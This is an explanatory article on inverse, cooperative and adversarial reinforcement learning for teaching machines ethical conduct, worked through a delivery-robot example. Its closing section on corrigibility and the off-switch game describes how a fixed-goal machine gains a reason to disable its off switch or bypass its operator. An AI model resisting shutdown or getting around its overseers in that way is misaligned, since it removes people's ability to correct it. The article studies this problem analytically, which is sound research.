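# Cooperative and adversarial inverse reinforcement learning for teaching machines ethical behaviour

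## Learning a reward from people, and the roles people can play

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that infer what a person values from what the person does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a rule for scoring outcomes, and a program finds the behaviour that scores highest, largely by trial and error. IRL starts from the behaviour and looks for the scoring rule behind it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, posed the problem in 1998, and *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) presented the first methods for solving it.

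Learning a reward from people is an attractive way to teach machines ethical behaviour because most people could demonstrate considerate conduct, but few could write a formula for it. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give "socially acceptable" behaviour as an example of something a designer would struggle to specify by hand.

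Cooperative IRL (CIRL) and adversarial IRL (AIRL) are variants of IRL that address different criticisms of the original method. CIRL treats the person as a partner who shares a goal with the machine and can teach it. AIRL trains a reward through a contest between two parts of the algorithm, so "adversarial" does not refer to a hostile person.

### A delivery robot and its reward

Suppose a robot carries parcels along city pavements. The *state* is whatever matters about the situation at a given moment, such as where the robot is, whether it still has the parcel, and where people are standing. The robot's *actions* are the moves it can make, and the *dynamics* of the environment determine which state follows each move. A *reward function* scores states or actions, and the robot tries to maximise the total reward over time, usually with a discount that makes later rewards count for less. A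 *policy* is a rule that gives the robot's action, or the probability of each action, in each state.

Suppose a robot earns 10 points for a delivery and loses 1 for each move. The short route takes four moves but runs through a bus stop, where the robot would have to shove past someone waiting. The long route takes six moves and meets nobody. Ignoring the discount, the short route scores 6 and the long one 4, so the robot takes the short route and shoves the person. A penalty, w, for pushing into a person can change this. If w is 5, the short route scores only 1, so the robot takes the long one.

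A designer could type in the 5, but real pavements also have prams, dogs and wet cement, and each needs a weight that trades off sensibly against the rest. *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2021) describes the same problem with a car joining a motorway. A reward for matching the speed of the traffic leaves out the need for a safe gap, and adding the gap means retuning the reward. With IRL, a person steers the robot by remote control instead. Each recorded sequence of states and actions is a *demonstration*, and the algorithm searches for a reward under which the demonstrations make sense.

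Copying a person's behaviour is often easier than learning the reward behind it. *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* (Adams, Cody and Beling, 2022) reports experiments by Piot, Geist and Pietquin in which direct imitation did better when the reward was complicated and the environment stayed the same, but learning a reward did better once the environment changed. A copied policy of turning left at the kiosk is no use if the kiosk has moved, whereas a robot that has learned the reward can work out a new route.

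### One expert, seen from outside

Classical IRL assumes a single expert who acts optimally while the machine watches. If an optimal operator takes the long route, then 4 must be at least 6 − w, so the machine can infer from this one trip that w is at least 2.

People do not act optimally, and a method that treats every slip as a considered choice will learn nonsense. The usual repair is the *noisy-rationality* model, also called Boltzmann rationality, which Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, brought to the problem in 2007. The probability of an action grows with the exponential of its value:

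P(a | s) = exp(β · Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β · Q(s, a′))

Q(s, a) is the total reward a person can expect from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The sum in the denominator runs over every available action a′, so the probabilities add up to one. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the person chooses the better action. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows without limit the chance of error approaches zero.

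If we treat the choice of route as one action and set β to 1, an operator whose penalty is 5 goes round the bus stop with probability 0.95, compared with 0.12 for an operator with no penalty. One trip round the stop favours the considerate reward over the indifferent one by about eight to one, and the learner uses Bayes' rule to combine this ratio with its prior odds. If β is 0.1, the same trip favours the considerate reward by only 1.3 to 1, so how much a machine learns from a demonstration depends heavily on how competent it assumes the demonstrator is.

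In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) applied the exponential to whole routes instead of single actions. They used data from real people, 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh who covered more than 100,000 miles in twelve weeks. On trips held back from training, the most likely route under their model overlapped with the driver's actual route for 79% of the distance, against 72% for a prediction based on travel time. This is decent evidence that the exponential model can capture something about human choices, although the task had no ethical content and the drivers were not trying to teach.

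The formula also has a theoretical basis. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) derives it by assuming only that a person settles for a good-enough option, one that falls short of the best by a fixed amount on average. But as *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out, a perfectly noisy-rational person would have to estimate the value of every action exactly and then choose among the actions imperfectly. Human mistakes often start earlier. If an operator drives straight through because they never saw the passenger behind the shelter, the formula can treat this only as a random slip or as a sign of not caring. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), standard methods also fix β as one figure for the overall noisiness of human feedback, which suits random errors much better than a bias that pushes everyone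 the same way.

### Where the single teacher falls short

Even a flawless expert can be a poor teacher. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a person who makes coffee efficiently while a robot watches. The robot doesn't see where the spare supplies are, or what to do about a pot left on the hotplate. Similarly, an experienced robot operator who knows that the bus stop is crowded at eight will send the parcel at ten, by a short route that passes nobody, so the recording contains no evidence about w. A good teacher would do something less efficient, such as driving the robot up to a queue to show it turning away. Classical IRL would misinterpret this, because it treats a needless detour as evidence that the person likes detours. CIRL was designed to address this problem by modelling teaching as a game in which the person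 benefits from the machine's learning and so has a reason to act informatively.

Another difficulty, *reward ambiguity*, remains however well the person teaches, because many different reward functions explain the same behaviour. The inequality above allows both w = 2.5 and w = 200. It also allows a reward of zero everywhere, which makes all behaviours equally good, a problem Ng and Russell already called "degeneracy". The operator may also have been avoiding the cracked paving at the bus stop rather than the passenger.

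Some of this ambiguity is harmless. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) derived how much ambiguity remains even with unlimited data. They stress that it matters only where the remaining rewards would lead to different results in the intended use. A robot that never leaves its one street, where the detour takes two extra moves, goes round the passenger whether the penalty w is 2.5 or 200. On a street where the detour takes five extra moves, a robot with w at 2.5 pushes through.

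One form of ambiguity, *potential shaping*, is particularly hard to spot. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from state s to state s′, where γ is the discount factor and Φ gives each state an arbitrary number, with zero for the end of the trip. Along a complete route, the additions cancel except for a term that depends on the starting point. All routes from that point therefore shift by the same amount and keep their ranking, so no demonstration of optimal behaviour can reveal whether the reward includes these extra terms. Fu and colleagues explain how the terms can cause harm when the environment changes. A learned reward may contain a bonus for turning left at a junction because left used to lead towards the customer's door. The bonus still applies after roadworks, even if turning left now leads into a crowd.

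Fu and colleagues designed AIRL largely to separate the underlying reward from this shaping, and also to make IRL work in large, complicated environments. Their argument implies that the reward learned by IRL is independent of the environment's dynamics only if the method has removed the shaping. This undercuts a claim in the survey by Adams and colleagues, which describes the learned reward as independent of those dynamics.

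Demonstrations under varied conditions also help identify the reward. Earlier proofs showed that demonstrations under one set of dynamics identify it only partly, but that two sufficiently different sets can be enough. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) builds on these proofs with a method that chooses the conditions under which the expert should demonstrate next. The method learned equally transferable rewards from as little as a fifth of the demonstrations that competing methods needed. Its guarantees assume an expert with a known level of noise, and they weaken in proportion to how far the real expert departs from that assumption.

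The last weakness is that the method treats several teachers as one. Ziebart and colleagues pooled their 25 drivers into one "collective utility function", which seems reasonable for a taste in road types but less so for the treatment of bystanders. Suppose half the robot's operators set the penalty at 5 and the other half at 0. The pooled recordings show the robot going round about half the time, so a learner that assumes a single noisy teacher will estimate that w is about 2. That value means having no preference between the routes, a view that none of the operators holds.

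Having several demonstrators does not by itself solve this. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, take many imperfect demonstrators, each with a stated limit on how far they fall short of the best behaviour, and keep only the rewards compatible with all of them. Adding demonstrators can only shrink this set of rewards. But the method assumes that everyone pursues one true reward with unequal skill, whereas operators who disagree about bystanders pursue different rewards. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, address the problem more directly by learning separate weights over moral values for each agent, though they tested this only in simulation. Knowing everyone's weights would still not settle whose weights the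 robot ought to use. Neither CIRL nor AIRL was designed to address disagreement. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention groups of people with competing objectives as a possible extension of their CIRL game, and the original AIRL method fits one reward to all the demonstrations it receives.

### Judging instead of showing

Someone who cannot steer a robot can usually still say which of two trips was better. A *preference comparison* is a judgement of this kind, and a common formula for learning from it, given for instance in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025), is

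P(trip 1 preferred to trip 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

and r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of the two trips. It is the noisy-rationality model again, with two options and β absorbed into the scale of the reward.

Jeon and colleagues build on this similarity with a general scheme that treats nearly everything a person does around a robot as a choice from a set of options. A demonstration is a choice among all the trips the person could have made. Pressing the off switch is a choice of the halted trip over the one the robot was about to complete. The scheme also shows that if both recorded trips in a comparison end at the customer's door, preferring one gives no information about the value of arriving, whereas a demonstration does, because the operator could have driven somewhere else.

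Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's comparisons to train a policy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how people compare outputs, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the policy then trains on the predicted reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started as. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used human comparisons of short stretches of behaviour for Atari games and simulated robots. With language models, people compare pairs of answers instead. Skalse and colleagues note that comparisons alone cannot distinguish two rewards that rank every pair of trips identically, so the reward remains ambiguous.

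### Four roles, and two meanings of "adversarial"

People therefore enter these systems in quite different capacities.

| Role | What the person does | With the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | Performs the task while the machine records | Steers the robot round the bus stop |
| Collaborator | Works with the machine towards a shared goal, and can adapt to what it has yet to learn | Drives up to a queue on purpose to show the robot how to treat one |
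| Judge | Evaluates behaviour without having to produce it | Watches two recorded trips and picks the better |
| Human adversary | Deliberately tries to make the learning system fail | Steps out from behind a van to provoke a collision |

A program can stand in for the person in any of these roles, as it did in the founding papers of both variants. Fu and colleagues generated demonstrations by training a policy on a known reward, which they hid from the learning algorithm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also computed the behaviour of their "human". *Simulated humans* are inexpensive, and they let researchers check a learned reward against the true one, which is impossible with a real person. However, they behave as their programmers assumed people would. If a simulated human follows the noisy-rationality formula, a successful test shows that the algorithm can invert the formula but gives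 no evidence that people follow it.

The table also shows that the "adversaries" in adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) are a classifier and the agent's policy. The classifier learns to tell the demonstrations from the agent's own behaviour, while the agent learns to produce behaviour that the classifier labels as a demonstration. People take part as demonstrators, as the taxi drivers did, and the method relies on them performing the task well. AIRL was not designed to deal with adversaries in the everyday sense, such as someone who gives a robot misleading demonstrations or looks for situations in which it will hurt somebody.

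### What makes a task ethical

An *ethical task* is a test in which the agent's assigned goal can conflict with a norm or with someone else's welfare. The delivery robot faces one at the bus stop, because the quickest way to do its job is to shove a stranger. Navigating an empty warehouse is not an ethical task, however complicated the route, and neither is predicting which road a taxi driver will take.

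A test of ethical behaviour must put the robot's goal in conflict with someone else's welfare. If the shortest route had no passenger on it, a robot with no penalty for harm would still behave impeccably, and its behaviour would not show what it had learned. A useful test therefore requires the robot to give something up to be considerate, and preferably varies how much, since a robot that gives up two moves for a stranger may not give up five. Even then, the test measures conduct against a standard that somebody chose, and whether human behaviour can show what that standard should be is a separate question.

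## Theory of the person as collaborator

An operator might slow down one trip to teach a delivery robot, hoping that later trips will go better. In their 2016 paper on cooperative IRL (CIRL), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues worked out when this is worthwhile and how the robot should learn from a person who does it. Most of the work that followed consists of theorems and tests on simulated humans, so it describes what ideal partners would do. Experiments are needed to find out whether real people teach this way.

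### The rules of the game

With the delivery robot as the example, a CIRL game consists of:

- *States* (S): the possible situations, as in ordinary reinforcement learning.
- *Actions* (A_H and A_R): one set for the person, who might steer or wait, and one for the robot.
- *Transition rule* (T): the dynamics, which here depend on the actions of both players.
- *Reward parameters* (Θ): the possible values of θ, a number or list of numbers that captures what the person cares about. Here θ is the penalty w for pushing into someone.
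- *Reward function* (R): a single score, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), that both players receive.
- *Starting distribution* (P₀): the probability of each combination of first state and θ, which both players know.
- *Discount factor* (γ): the usual discount on later rewards, a number between 0 and 1.

The initial state and a value of θ are drawn at random, and only the person sees θ. At each step, both players observe the state, choose their actions and then see each other's actions. The robot's policy can depend on past states and actions but not on past rewards, so the robot cannot infer θ from the rewards.

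In CIRL the robot has one fixed goal, which is to maximise the person's reward, and it gets better at this as it learns what that reward is. It does not adopt the person's desires as its own. If it did, a robot that inferred from people's morning behaviour that they want coffee would want coffee for itself. Fern and colleagues had already studied a helper that infers a hidden goal, but they modelled the person as part of the environment. CIRL treats the person as a player in the game, so it can also be used to study how the person ought to behave.

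The definition also assumes that the person knows θ exactly, that θ never changes, and that the true θ is in Θ. If Θ covers only penalties for pushing people, the robot can't learn about wet cement, however much the person teaches it. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, studied a related game in which a robot follows orders, and showed that a robot whose model leaves out something the person cares about can keep making mistakes indefinitely.

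*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) drops the assumption that people already know what they want. In its simulations, assistance helped most types of people who were still learning their preferences, but a robot that ignored this learning could lead to worse results than having no robot.

CIRL is a theory of how one person's values pass to one machine, and its definition doesn't require those values, represented by θ, to include concern for other people. An operator who sets the penalty for shoving strangers at zero still fits the definition, and the robot will learn to shove them.

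### Why a shared reward leads to teaching

Because both players receive the person's reward, the robot's future successes and failures count for the person too. Each of the person's actions therefore matters both for the reward it earns immediately and for how it changes the robot's beliefs about θ, which affect everything the robot does later.

Suppose the robot works for the operator whose penalty is 5 and currently treats pushing past people as nearly harmless. Each time it shoves through the bus stop, it earns 1 by the operator's standards, compared with 4 for going round. A demonstration that wastes three moves loses 3 points, which the operator recovers the first time the robot meets a crowded stop. If the robot will meet ten crowded stops, the operator gains 27 points overall, ignoring the discount. If the robot is about to go out of service, the operator has no reason to give the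 demonstration.

The robot likewise has an incentive to learn. It can get more reward if it knows θ, so it has a reason to watch closely, and to ask a question or try something out when the answer is worth the delay. CIRL needs no added bonus for teaching or curiosity. Research on optimal teaching makes fast learning the stated objective, whereas in CIRL it arises only as far as it serves the person's reward. In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2020) trained agents together and told only one of them the task. The agents similarly came to share information, seek it and answer questions. The robot's uncertainty about θ can also give it a reason to let the person switch it off, an argument known as the off-switch game.

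Economists study a similar relationship between an employer and an employee, but employees have desires of their own. In CIRL, the robot has the same goal as the person and differs only in having less information. The theory assumes that somebody has built the robot with this goal, but does not explain how to do so.

### What the robot needs to remember

Games in which two players know different things are hard to solve. Each player must generally reason about everything the other may have privately seen, and the time needed can grow doubly exponentially with the size of the problem. CIRL games are easier because the only private information is θ, which is fixed and learned by the person at the start.

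Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this by imagining a coordinator who sees whatever both players see but does not know θ. At each step the coordinator gives the robot an action and the person a rule, such as "go round the stop if your penalty is above 2, and otherwise drive through". The person applies the rule to the real θ. The game now has a single decision-maker, the coordinator, who is uncertain about part of the state. This makes it a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), for which general solution methods exist. The number of hidden states is just the number of world states multiplied by the number of possible values of θ, and every pair of policies in the original game has an equivalent in the POMDP.

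It follows that an optimal robot needs to keep track of only two things, the current state and its belief about θ, meaning the probability it gives to each possible value. Two histories that lead to the same state and the same belief call for the same action, however different they were. The robot updates its belief b with Bayes' rule:

b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) · P(a_H | s, b, θ)

The last factor is the probability that a person with reward θ would have chosen the action that the robot saw. If β is 1, each trip round the bus stop is about eight times as likely under a penalty of 5 as under no penalty. A robot that starts undecided between the two therefore assigns the penalty of 5 a probability of 89% after one trip and 98% after two. The robot doesn't need to store the trips, because the updated probabilities already account for them.

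The calculation works only if the robot has the right formula for how the person chooses. A person who is teaching chooses differently from one who is just doing the job, so the robot has to identify which the person is doing.

### Paperclips and staples

A small example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues shows why a person should sometimes depart from the best action. It belongs to the subclass of *apprenticeship* games, in which the person acts during a learning phase and the robot then works alone. A person and a robot make office supplies. The person goes first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot sees this choice and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. The person's preference θ lies between 0 and 1, and every value is equally likely. A paperclip is worth θ, and a staple is worth 1 − θ.

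Suppose θ is 0.49, a very slight preference for staples. An expert who ignores the robot makes two staples, worth 1.02, because one of each is worth only 1. A robot that expects such an expert concludes that θ is below 0.5. It gets no more information, so its best policy is to act on the average of the values it still considers possible, which is 0.25. It makes 90 staples, which are worth 90 × 0.51 = 45.9 at the person's true preference.

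If the person makes one of each instead, the robot concludes that θ is 0.5, since an expert would be willing to do this only at that value. The robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50, so the person has given up 0.02 to gain 4.1.

To find out when this is worth doing, we can add up what both players make. The person is really choosing between three combined outcomes:

| The person makes | The robot replies with | Total value |
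|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 90 staples | 92(1 − θ) |
| One of each | 50 of each | 51 |
| Two paperclips | 90 paperclips | 92θ |

The person should make one of each when 51 is at least 92(1 − θ) and at least 92θ, which means that θ is from 41/92 to 51/92, or about 0.446 to 0.554. The expert does so only when θ is exactly 0.5.

If the robot realises that the person is doing this, its replies stay the same. Two staples now imply an average θ of about 0.22, so making 90 staples is still the best reply, and one of each still implies an average of 0.5. Neither player can do better by changing only their own policy. Hadfield-Menell calls such a pair of policies a *pedagogic equilibrium*, a term he credits to earlier work by Fisac and colleagues. It is also called a pragmatic-pedagogic equilibrium, because the person is pedagogic in choosing actions for what they reveal and the robot is pragmatic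 in interpreting the actions as chosen for that reason.

The example proves that expert demonstrations are not always the best way to teach a robot that expects them, but it does not prove that the difference is usually large. Averaged over all values of θ, the expert and the robot together earn 69, and teaching adds only about 0.27. The gain is small because most people have a clear preference, which the expert's action already conveys. It comes mostly from people with nearly balanced preferences, whom the robot would otherwise misjudge as having strong ones.

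Acting on the average of possible rewards can have unwelcome results in an ethical task. A robot that is 90% sure the operator doesn't mind shoving, and assigns a 10% probability to a penalty of 5, will plan as if the penalty were 0.5 and drive through the bus stop. Under the theory, this is optimal if the robot cannot learn more. The theory adds no extra caution about harm, so any caution has to come from the reward or from the chance to learn.

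### A test with 500 random rewards

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching in a navigation problem on a grid. The "person" steered a robot for the first half of the time while the robot watched. The experimenters then moved the robot to a random square and let it act alone. The reward depended on either 3 or 10 *features*, each strongest at one point on the map and weaker with distance. θ gave each feature a weight between −1 and 1, and the robot learned these weights with the maximum-entropy method of Ziebart and colleagues.

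For each of 500 random rewards, the researchers compared two ways of demonstrating. The expert simply collected as much reward as possible. The instructive demonstrator chose the route τ with the highest value of

θ · φ(τ) − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

Here φ(τ) is the total amount of each feature along the route, so the first term is the reward for the demonstration. φ_θ is the average amount of each feature the robot would expect from someone whose reward is θ. The second term penalises routes that would mislead the robot, and η sets the weight of this penalty. On a map with two attractive areas, the instructive demonstrator visited both, while the expert went straight to the better one and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the other.

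The main measure was *regret*, the difference between what the robot could have earned if it had known the true reward and what it did earn. Instructive demonstrations reduced average regret from 11.3 to 0.2 with 3 features, and from 16.1 to 4.3 with 10. With 10 features, the error in the robot's estimate of the weights fell only from 15.3 to 13.3. Good teaching evidently helped the robot behave well even though it did not learn the exact reward, which fits Skalse and colleagues' point that reward ambiguity matters only where it changes behaviour.

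A follow-up study varied how competent the robot assumed its teacher to be, and regret was lowest at intermediate levels. A robot that assumes its teacher acts randomly learns nothing from a demonstration. Assuming perfection also limits learning, because many different rewards would lead a perfect teacher to take the same route, and the robot cannot tell which of them is right.

Every "human" in this experiment was a program. The instructive one had access to the features, and the researchers had designed its rule around the robot's learning method and tuned η in advance. Few human operators could compute φ_θ. The task also had no ethical content, since nobody on the grid could be harmed. The experiment does show that an unmodified standard IRL algorithm can learn far more from a demonstrator that takes into account how the algorithm learns. Only the demonstrator adapted, so the experiment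 left open how much more the pair could gain if the robot also interpreted the demonstrations as teaching.

### Solving larger games

Answering that question requires solving the whole game, which takes a lot of computation because the coordinator has so many options. At each step, it must choose an action for the robot and a complete rule for the person, with an action for every possible θ. If the person has 3 actions and θ has 6 possible values, there are 3⁶ = 729 such rules. If the robot also has 3 actions, the coordinator has 729 × 3 = 2,187 options per step.

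Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to avoid the rules altogether. A planning algorithm works backwards from the end of the game, so by the time it considers a given step it already knows how the robot would respond to each of the person's actions. The person knows θ and has nothing left to find out about the state. The algorithm can therefore calculate directly which action is best for a person with each θ:

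value(plan, s) = R(s) + γ · max over a_H of Σ T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R) · value(rest of plan after a_H, s′)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′. The algorithm now has to search only over the robot's own actions, of which there are 3 in the example, instead of 2,187 options. Malik and colleagues proved that it still finds the optimal policy.

Malik and colleagues tested their method on a cooking game. A person wants a particular dish, but the robot doesn't know which, and at each step they each add one ingredient or none. With two ingredients and three possible recipes, the older method took 395 seconds and the new one 0.11. With four recipes the older method ran out of memory, while the new one took less than half a second even with six. An approximate version solved a game with around ten billion states, which is large for a POMDP but, as they acknowledge, still far from the real world.

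The method also removes the assumption that the person plays perfectly. Instead of taking the maximum over the person's actions, the algorithm can average over them, weighting each by the probability that an imperfect person would choose it. Any model of the person, including the noisy-rationality formula, works if its probabilities depend only on the value of each action. The method still can't account for a person who fails to notice the passenger behind the shelter, because that person is using the wrong action values.

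The solutions contain some surprising behaviour. In one game the dish is either a sandwich, made from two pieces of bread and one of meat, or a soup, made from one piece of bread, one of meat and two tomatoes. The robot begins with meat, which both dishes need. A person who wants soup then adds a tomato, while a person who wants a sandwich does nothing. Waiting wastes a turn, but adding bread would be ambiguous because the soup needs it too. The robot infers from the wait that the person wants a sandwich, because someone who wanted soup would have added a tomato.

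In the games tested, the CIRL pair always made the right dish, whereas a pair in which the person ignored the robot and the robot used ordinary IRL failed up to half the time. Another test, with four recipes, separated the effects of the person's behaviour and the robot's assumptions. When the simulated person taught, the pair succeeded more than 90% of the time, even if the person made noisy mistakes. When the person did not teach, success fell to about 70%, or about 40% if the person also made noisy mistakes. Most of the benefit of CIRL in this game therefore depended on the person teaching.

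### Learning and acting at the same time

In the usual alternative to this kind of game, the machine first collects feedback and fits a reward to it, then optimises that reward. Shah, Freire and colleagues (2020) compared the two approaches in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, using the name *assistance game* for the broader family that includes CIRL. *AssistanceZero* (2025) defines an assistance game as one in which an assistant and a user share a reward function that the assistant is initially unsure about.

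A two-stage system first learns the reward and then acts on it. In an assistance game, a single policy handles both learning and acting, so the machine can plan around what it expects to learn later. In one example from the 2020 comparison, a robot has to bake a pie while the only person who knows the right filling is busy. A robot that must learn the reward before acting has to wait or guess. A robot in an assistance game makes the dough, which every pie needs, and leaves the filling until the person is free.

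A machine can use the same reasoning to decide which questions to ask. Suppose our delivery robot considers penalties of 5 and 0 equally likely, and the delay from asking the operator takes half a point off its score. If the bus stop is crowded and the robot doesn't ask, its best choice is the long route, worth 4. If it asks, half the time it will learn that it can take the short route, worth 6, so its average rises to 5, or 4.5 after subtracting the delay, and asking is the better choice.

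Suppose the stop is crowded on only one trip in five. Asking before setting off loses half a point and gains an average of 0.2, so a robot that must finish learning before it acts should not ask. An assistant can set off, look at the stop and ask only if people are there. This gives a small net gain and spares the operator pointless questions.

Shah, in *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, gives another reason not to optimise an inferred reward directly. His method learns what people want from the way they have left their surroundings. If a vase is still standing in a busy room, for instance, people have probably been taking care not to knock it over. But a reward inferred this way rates the existing state of the room very highly, so a robot that maximised it would tend to leave everything as it is. Shah therefore treats the inference as a starting belief,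 which the robot revises as it interacts with the person.

The evidence in the 2020 comparison is theoretical argument and small simulated environments, and the advantage has a drawback. According to the forum post *human ai collaboration*, learning preferences and learning to coordinate are hard to do at the same time with deep reinforcement learning, so researchers on "the CIRL agenda" usually simplify the problem to preference learning by a single agent. This simplification leaves out how the two players come to understand each other.

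### The coordination problem

An optimal pair of policies is the best that two players could do if they agreed on a plan before the person learned θ. The imaginary coordinator gives each player its part of that plan. Real people don't follow instructions from a POMDP solver, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call it "clearly infeasible" to program both players in this way. They leave open how two independent players would arrive at matching policies.

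This can go badly wrong in the office supplies example. Suppose the robot reads the person's action backwards, answering two paperclips with 90 staples and two staples with 90 paperclips. A person who knows this and cares only about staples will make two paperclips, for a total value of 90, nearly as good as the 92 they would get with the natural code. This pair of policies is also an equilibrium, because neither player can gain by changing policy alone. But if the players follow policies from different equilibria, with the person using the natural code and the robot using the backward one, the person makes two staples, the robot adds 90 paperclips, and the total value is 2.

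A misunderstanding is more plausible in the cooking game than in the paperclip example. A person might do nothing because they are looking for a knife, and a robot that expects teaching will become confident that they want a sandwich. Hadfield-Menell's dissertation reaches a general version of this result in a game where the person's actions serve only as signals. If the person and robot share a code, they can learn as well as is theoretically possible, but if the robot decodes information differently from how the person encodes it, performance can be arbitrarily bad. A robot that expects ordinary expert behaviour gives up some of the benefits of teaching, but a misunderstanding does less harm.

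One way to reduce the problem is to let the machine move first. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022) studies a game in which the machine announces its policy at the start of each round and the person then responds. In the main example, the person walks through a maze towards a target that the machine doesn't know, while the machine decides which doors to unlock. Each layout leads the person down a different path, so the machine can choose layouts that reveal more about the target. The players no longer need to agree on a code, because the person only has to respond sensibly to a policy they can see. The person does have to understand that policy, which is easy when it consists of open doors and much harder when it is a neural network.

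### Learning to coordinate by repetition

People who work together for long enough usually develop an understanding without agreeing on one in advance. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* that a person and an assistant can do this too, within limits, if each follows a suitable learning algorithm.

The game lasts for T rounds. In each round the person sees a preference θ, which may differ from the last one, and takes an action. The assistant sees the action but not θ, and responds. Both then receive a reward between 0 and 1. Unlike the robot in the original CIRL game, the assistant sees this reward. In practice somebody would have to supply it, perhaps by rating each response.

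Ananthakrishnan and colleagues measure success by *assistance regret*, which compares the pair's total reward with that of the best fixed pair of policies, chosen with hindsight:

α-regret = α · (total reward of the best fixed pair) − (total reward actually earned)

With α = 1, the learners have to match the best pair. The new algorithms achieve their guarantee with α = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, so in the long run the learners' average reward per round is at least about 63% of what the best fixed pair would have earned.

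The figure of 63% comes from diminishing returns in the assistant's task. The assistant's policy is in effect a menu with one response for each action the person can take, and the person chooses the response that best suits the current θ. The first few responses satisfy the most common preferences, so later ones help only with those that remain. This property, called *submodularity*, allows an algorithm to find a good menu without searching every combination of policies. There are about 30 billion combinations even with 10 preferences and 5 actions for each player.

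No efficient algorithm can guarantee a better fraction unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomised algorithms exist for every problem in the class NP. The proof uses *maximum coverage*, the known hard problem of choosing k sets from a collection so that together they contain as many elements as possible. If we treat each preference as an element, each response as the set of preferences it satisfies, and k as the number of signals the person can send, then finding the best menu is exactly this problem. It would still be hard if a single planner controlled both players, so the difficulty is computational and doesn't come from misunderstanding between them.

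To handle misunderstanding, the person's algorithm rarely changes its plan, and the assistant's algorithm adapts quickly when the plan changes. Over T rounds, the total shortfall against the 63% target then grows at most in proportion to T^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors. The bound on the average shortfall per round therefore shrinks slowly, and halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. If the players share a code from the beginning, so that the person can announce each new plan through a sequence of actions, the total grows only as T^(1/2), the best possible rate, and halving the bound on the average takes 4 times as many rounds. Whether a pair could reach this rate without first agreeing on a code is an open question.

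These results reduce the coordination problem but do not remove it. The assistant's role is realistic, since it needs to know only its own actions and the rewards it receives. However, the guarantee covers only a person who follows an optimisation algorithm that recalculates a joint plan from all past preferences.

The guarantee also requires the sequence of preferences to be fixed before the game begins. If an adversary can choose each preference in response to what the players have done, the players may never learn to coordinate. In one such game, with ten preferences and nine signals, the best fixed pair would satisfy at least 90% of the preferences. The adversary can hold any pair of learners to an average of 50%, below even the 63% target. People's preferences also change in response to the help they get, though people are not adversaries of this kind, and the theory currently offers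 no guarantee for such preferences.

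## Theory of when a machine should defer to a person

The most common safety claim about CIRL is that a machine unsure of a person's reward has a reason to accept that person's corrections, including being switched off. A machine with a fixed goal usually has a reason to resist correction. For example, a machine that has to deliver a parcel can't do so while it is off, so disabling its off switch makes the delivery more likely. Researchers call a machine *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or shut it down. In CIRL, corrigibility is supposed to follow from the machine's uncertainty, so nobody has to program it in separately.

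### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied this claim using a game with a single decision. A robot is considering an action but doesn't know what the action is worth to the person. It has three options:

- *Act* at once, without giving the person a chance to intervene.
- *Switch itself off*, which is worth 0.
- *Defer*, by announcing the action and letting the person either allow it or press the off switch.

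Suppose our delivery robot is considering a shortcut through a courtyard. It estimates a 0.4 probability that the residents are holding a funeral there, which would make the shortcut worth −10 to its operator instead of +10. The operator knows whether there is a funeral. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. Deferring to an operator who never makes mistakes is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the operator stops the robot whenever the shortcut would do harm.

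The robot loses nothing by deferring, because its goal is to maximise the operator's reward and the operator presses the switch only when acting would reduce that reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the person makes no mistakes, deferring is never worse than the other two options, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either well or badly. Even a robot that is 99% sure the shortcut is good gets an expected reward of 9.9 by deferring, compared with 9.8 by acting.

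The argument works only if the operator's choice depends on what the action is worth. If a faulty battery stopped the robot half the time, whether or not there was a funeral, waiting would be worth 1 and acting would be worth 2. A robot that models its operator as stopping it at random, as the battery does, has a reason to bypass the operator.

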